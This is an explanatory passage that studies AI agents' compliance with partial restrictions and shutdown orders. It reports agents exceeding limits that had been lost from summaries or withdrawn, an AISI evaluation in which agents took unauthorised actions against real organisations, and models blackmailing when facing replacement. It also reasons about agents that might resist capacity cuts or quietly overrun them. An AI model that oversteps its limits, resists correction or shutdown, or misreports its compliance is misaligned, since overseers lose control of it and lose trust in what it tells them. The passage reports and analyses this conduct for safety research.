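In ten further kinds of work, all with a forbidden action available, the violation rate was 62 per cent when the summary omitted the limits and 0 per cent when the agent could still see them. For four of these kinds of work, Ying and colleagues also tried a summary that kept the limits. The violation rate was 0 per cent with this summary, compared with 87 per cent with the one that omitted them. Urgency mattered much less. In the first experiment, when the limits were missing and a violation was possible, adding time pressure or similar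 demands raised the rate from 49 to 61 per cent.

The high figures are not evidence of resistance, because an agent that can no longer see a rule isn't defying it. The 9.3 per cent is more relevant, because those agents could still see their limits, but it fell to zero in the ten further kinds of work. In practice, an agent may obey a partial restriction at first and exceed it hours later because the instruction has disappeared. Operators can reduce this danger by repeating the limit in every summary or by enforcing it outside the model.

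Agents can also fail to notice that their authority has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed partway through a task. In 14 cases, the agents had tools that could have revealed the change, but a Qwen model still completed the task without authority in 11 of them, a Gemma model in 13, a GPT model in 8 and a Sonnet model in 9. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 cases it answered. An operator who quietly withdraws a permission can't count on the agent to check before it acts, so the tool has to reject the action.

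### Incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged cybersecurity incidents involving their models days before AISI disclosed one of its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the models were.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not all independent failures. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

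AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had everything needed to solve the task as intended. AISI hadn't explicitly told them to avoid some of the things they did, because it had assumed models with safety training wouldn't need telling.

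The incident in AISI's evaluation shows that an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle to its task, particularly if nobody has stated the limit. It is little evidence of whether the agents valued their own capacity, because they weren't responding to a cut or a shutdown order. One agent also left behind material that later agents found and used, and restricting that agent would not have removed the material.

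### How the explanations differ for mild restrictions

A model may resist shutdown because its instructions are unclear, because it persists with a task or because it has a real preference for capacity. These causes should produce different responses to a partial restriction. For example, one agent might care only about the earlier job, which needs two periods of full compute and is worth 100 points only if the agent finishes it. Another might care only about its own capacity, valuing full capacity at 30 points and any smaller share in proportion. The figures come from a short derivation, not a published result.

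| Order | Do the order and the job conflict? | Loss if only the job matters | Loss if only capacity matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 0.64, four periods left | No | 0 | 10.8 |
| Cut to 0.64, three periods left | Yes | 100 | 10.8 |
| Shutdown, job unfinished | Yes | 100 | 30 |
| Cut to 0.64, job finished | No | 0 | 10.8 |
| Shutdown, job finished | No | 0 | 30 |

A persistent agent resists a cut only to the extent that it threatens the job. It accepts a mild cut that leaves it enough time, but resists the same cut as strongly as shutdown if it would miss the deadline. An agent with a preference for capacity always has more reason to resist shutdown than a mild cut. Even after finishing its work, it would still have a reason to resist and would seek to have its capacity restored.

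Confusion about instructions should arise in the same cases as persistence, because the agent has to choose between the order and the job only when they conflict. Telling the agent clearly that the order comes first separates the two explanations. If the agent was only confused, this should remove the resistance at every restriction level, whereas a persistent agent may go on resisting, especially when it has a lot to lose.

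Partial orders can also be less clear than "Stop now" because they may not specify exactly what they restrict. Confusion could therefore cause more violations of mild orders than of severe ones, even though the agent loses less by obeying the mild ones. Most of these violations should disappear once the operator makes the order more specific.

The available evidence fits confusion and persistence better than a general preference for capacity. All three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested accepted shutdown once they had finished their task. In the main runs of Biyani and colleagues, cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance on all three sources, as one would expect if models mainly wanted to complete useful work. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the orders also differed in other ways, and the overseer's emergency halt produced even less non-compliance when there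 was no signature check. Blackmail by models facing replacement by a model with the same priorities is the hardest result to explain by persistence alone, but suspicion and bad reasoning may account for some of the blackmail.

A direct test would replace the order to stop with an order to cut effective capacity to 0.64. Researchers could vary whether the agent still had time to finish, and repeat the test with the job already done and with wording that gave the order priority. They would have to let the agent continue and measure its effective capacity, because it might agree fully in its first reply and then run at 0.70 for an hour.
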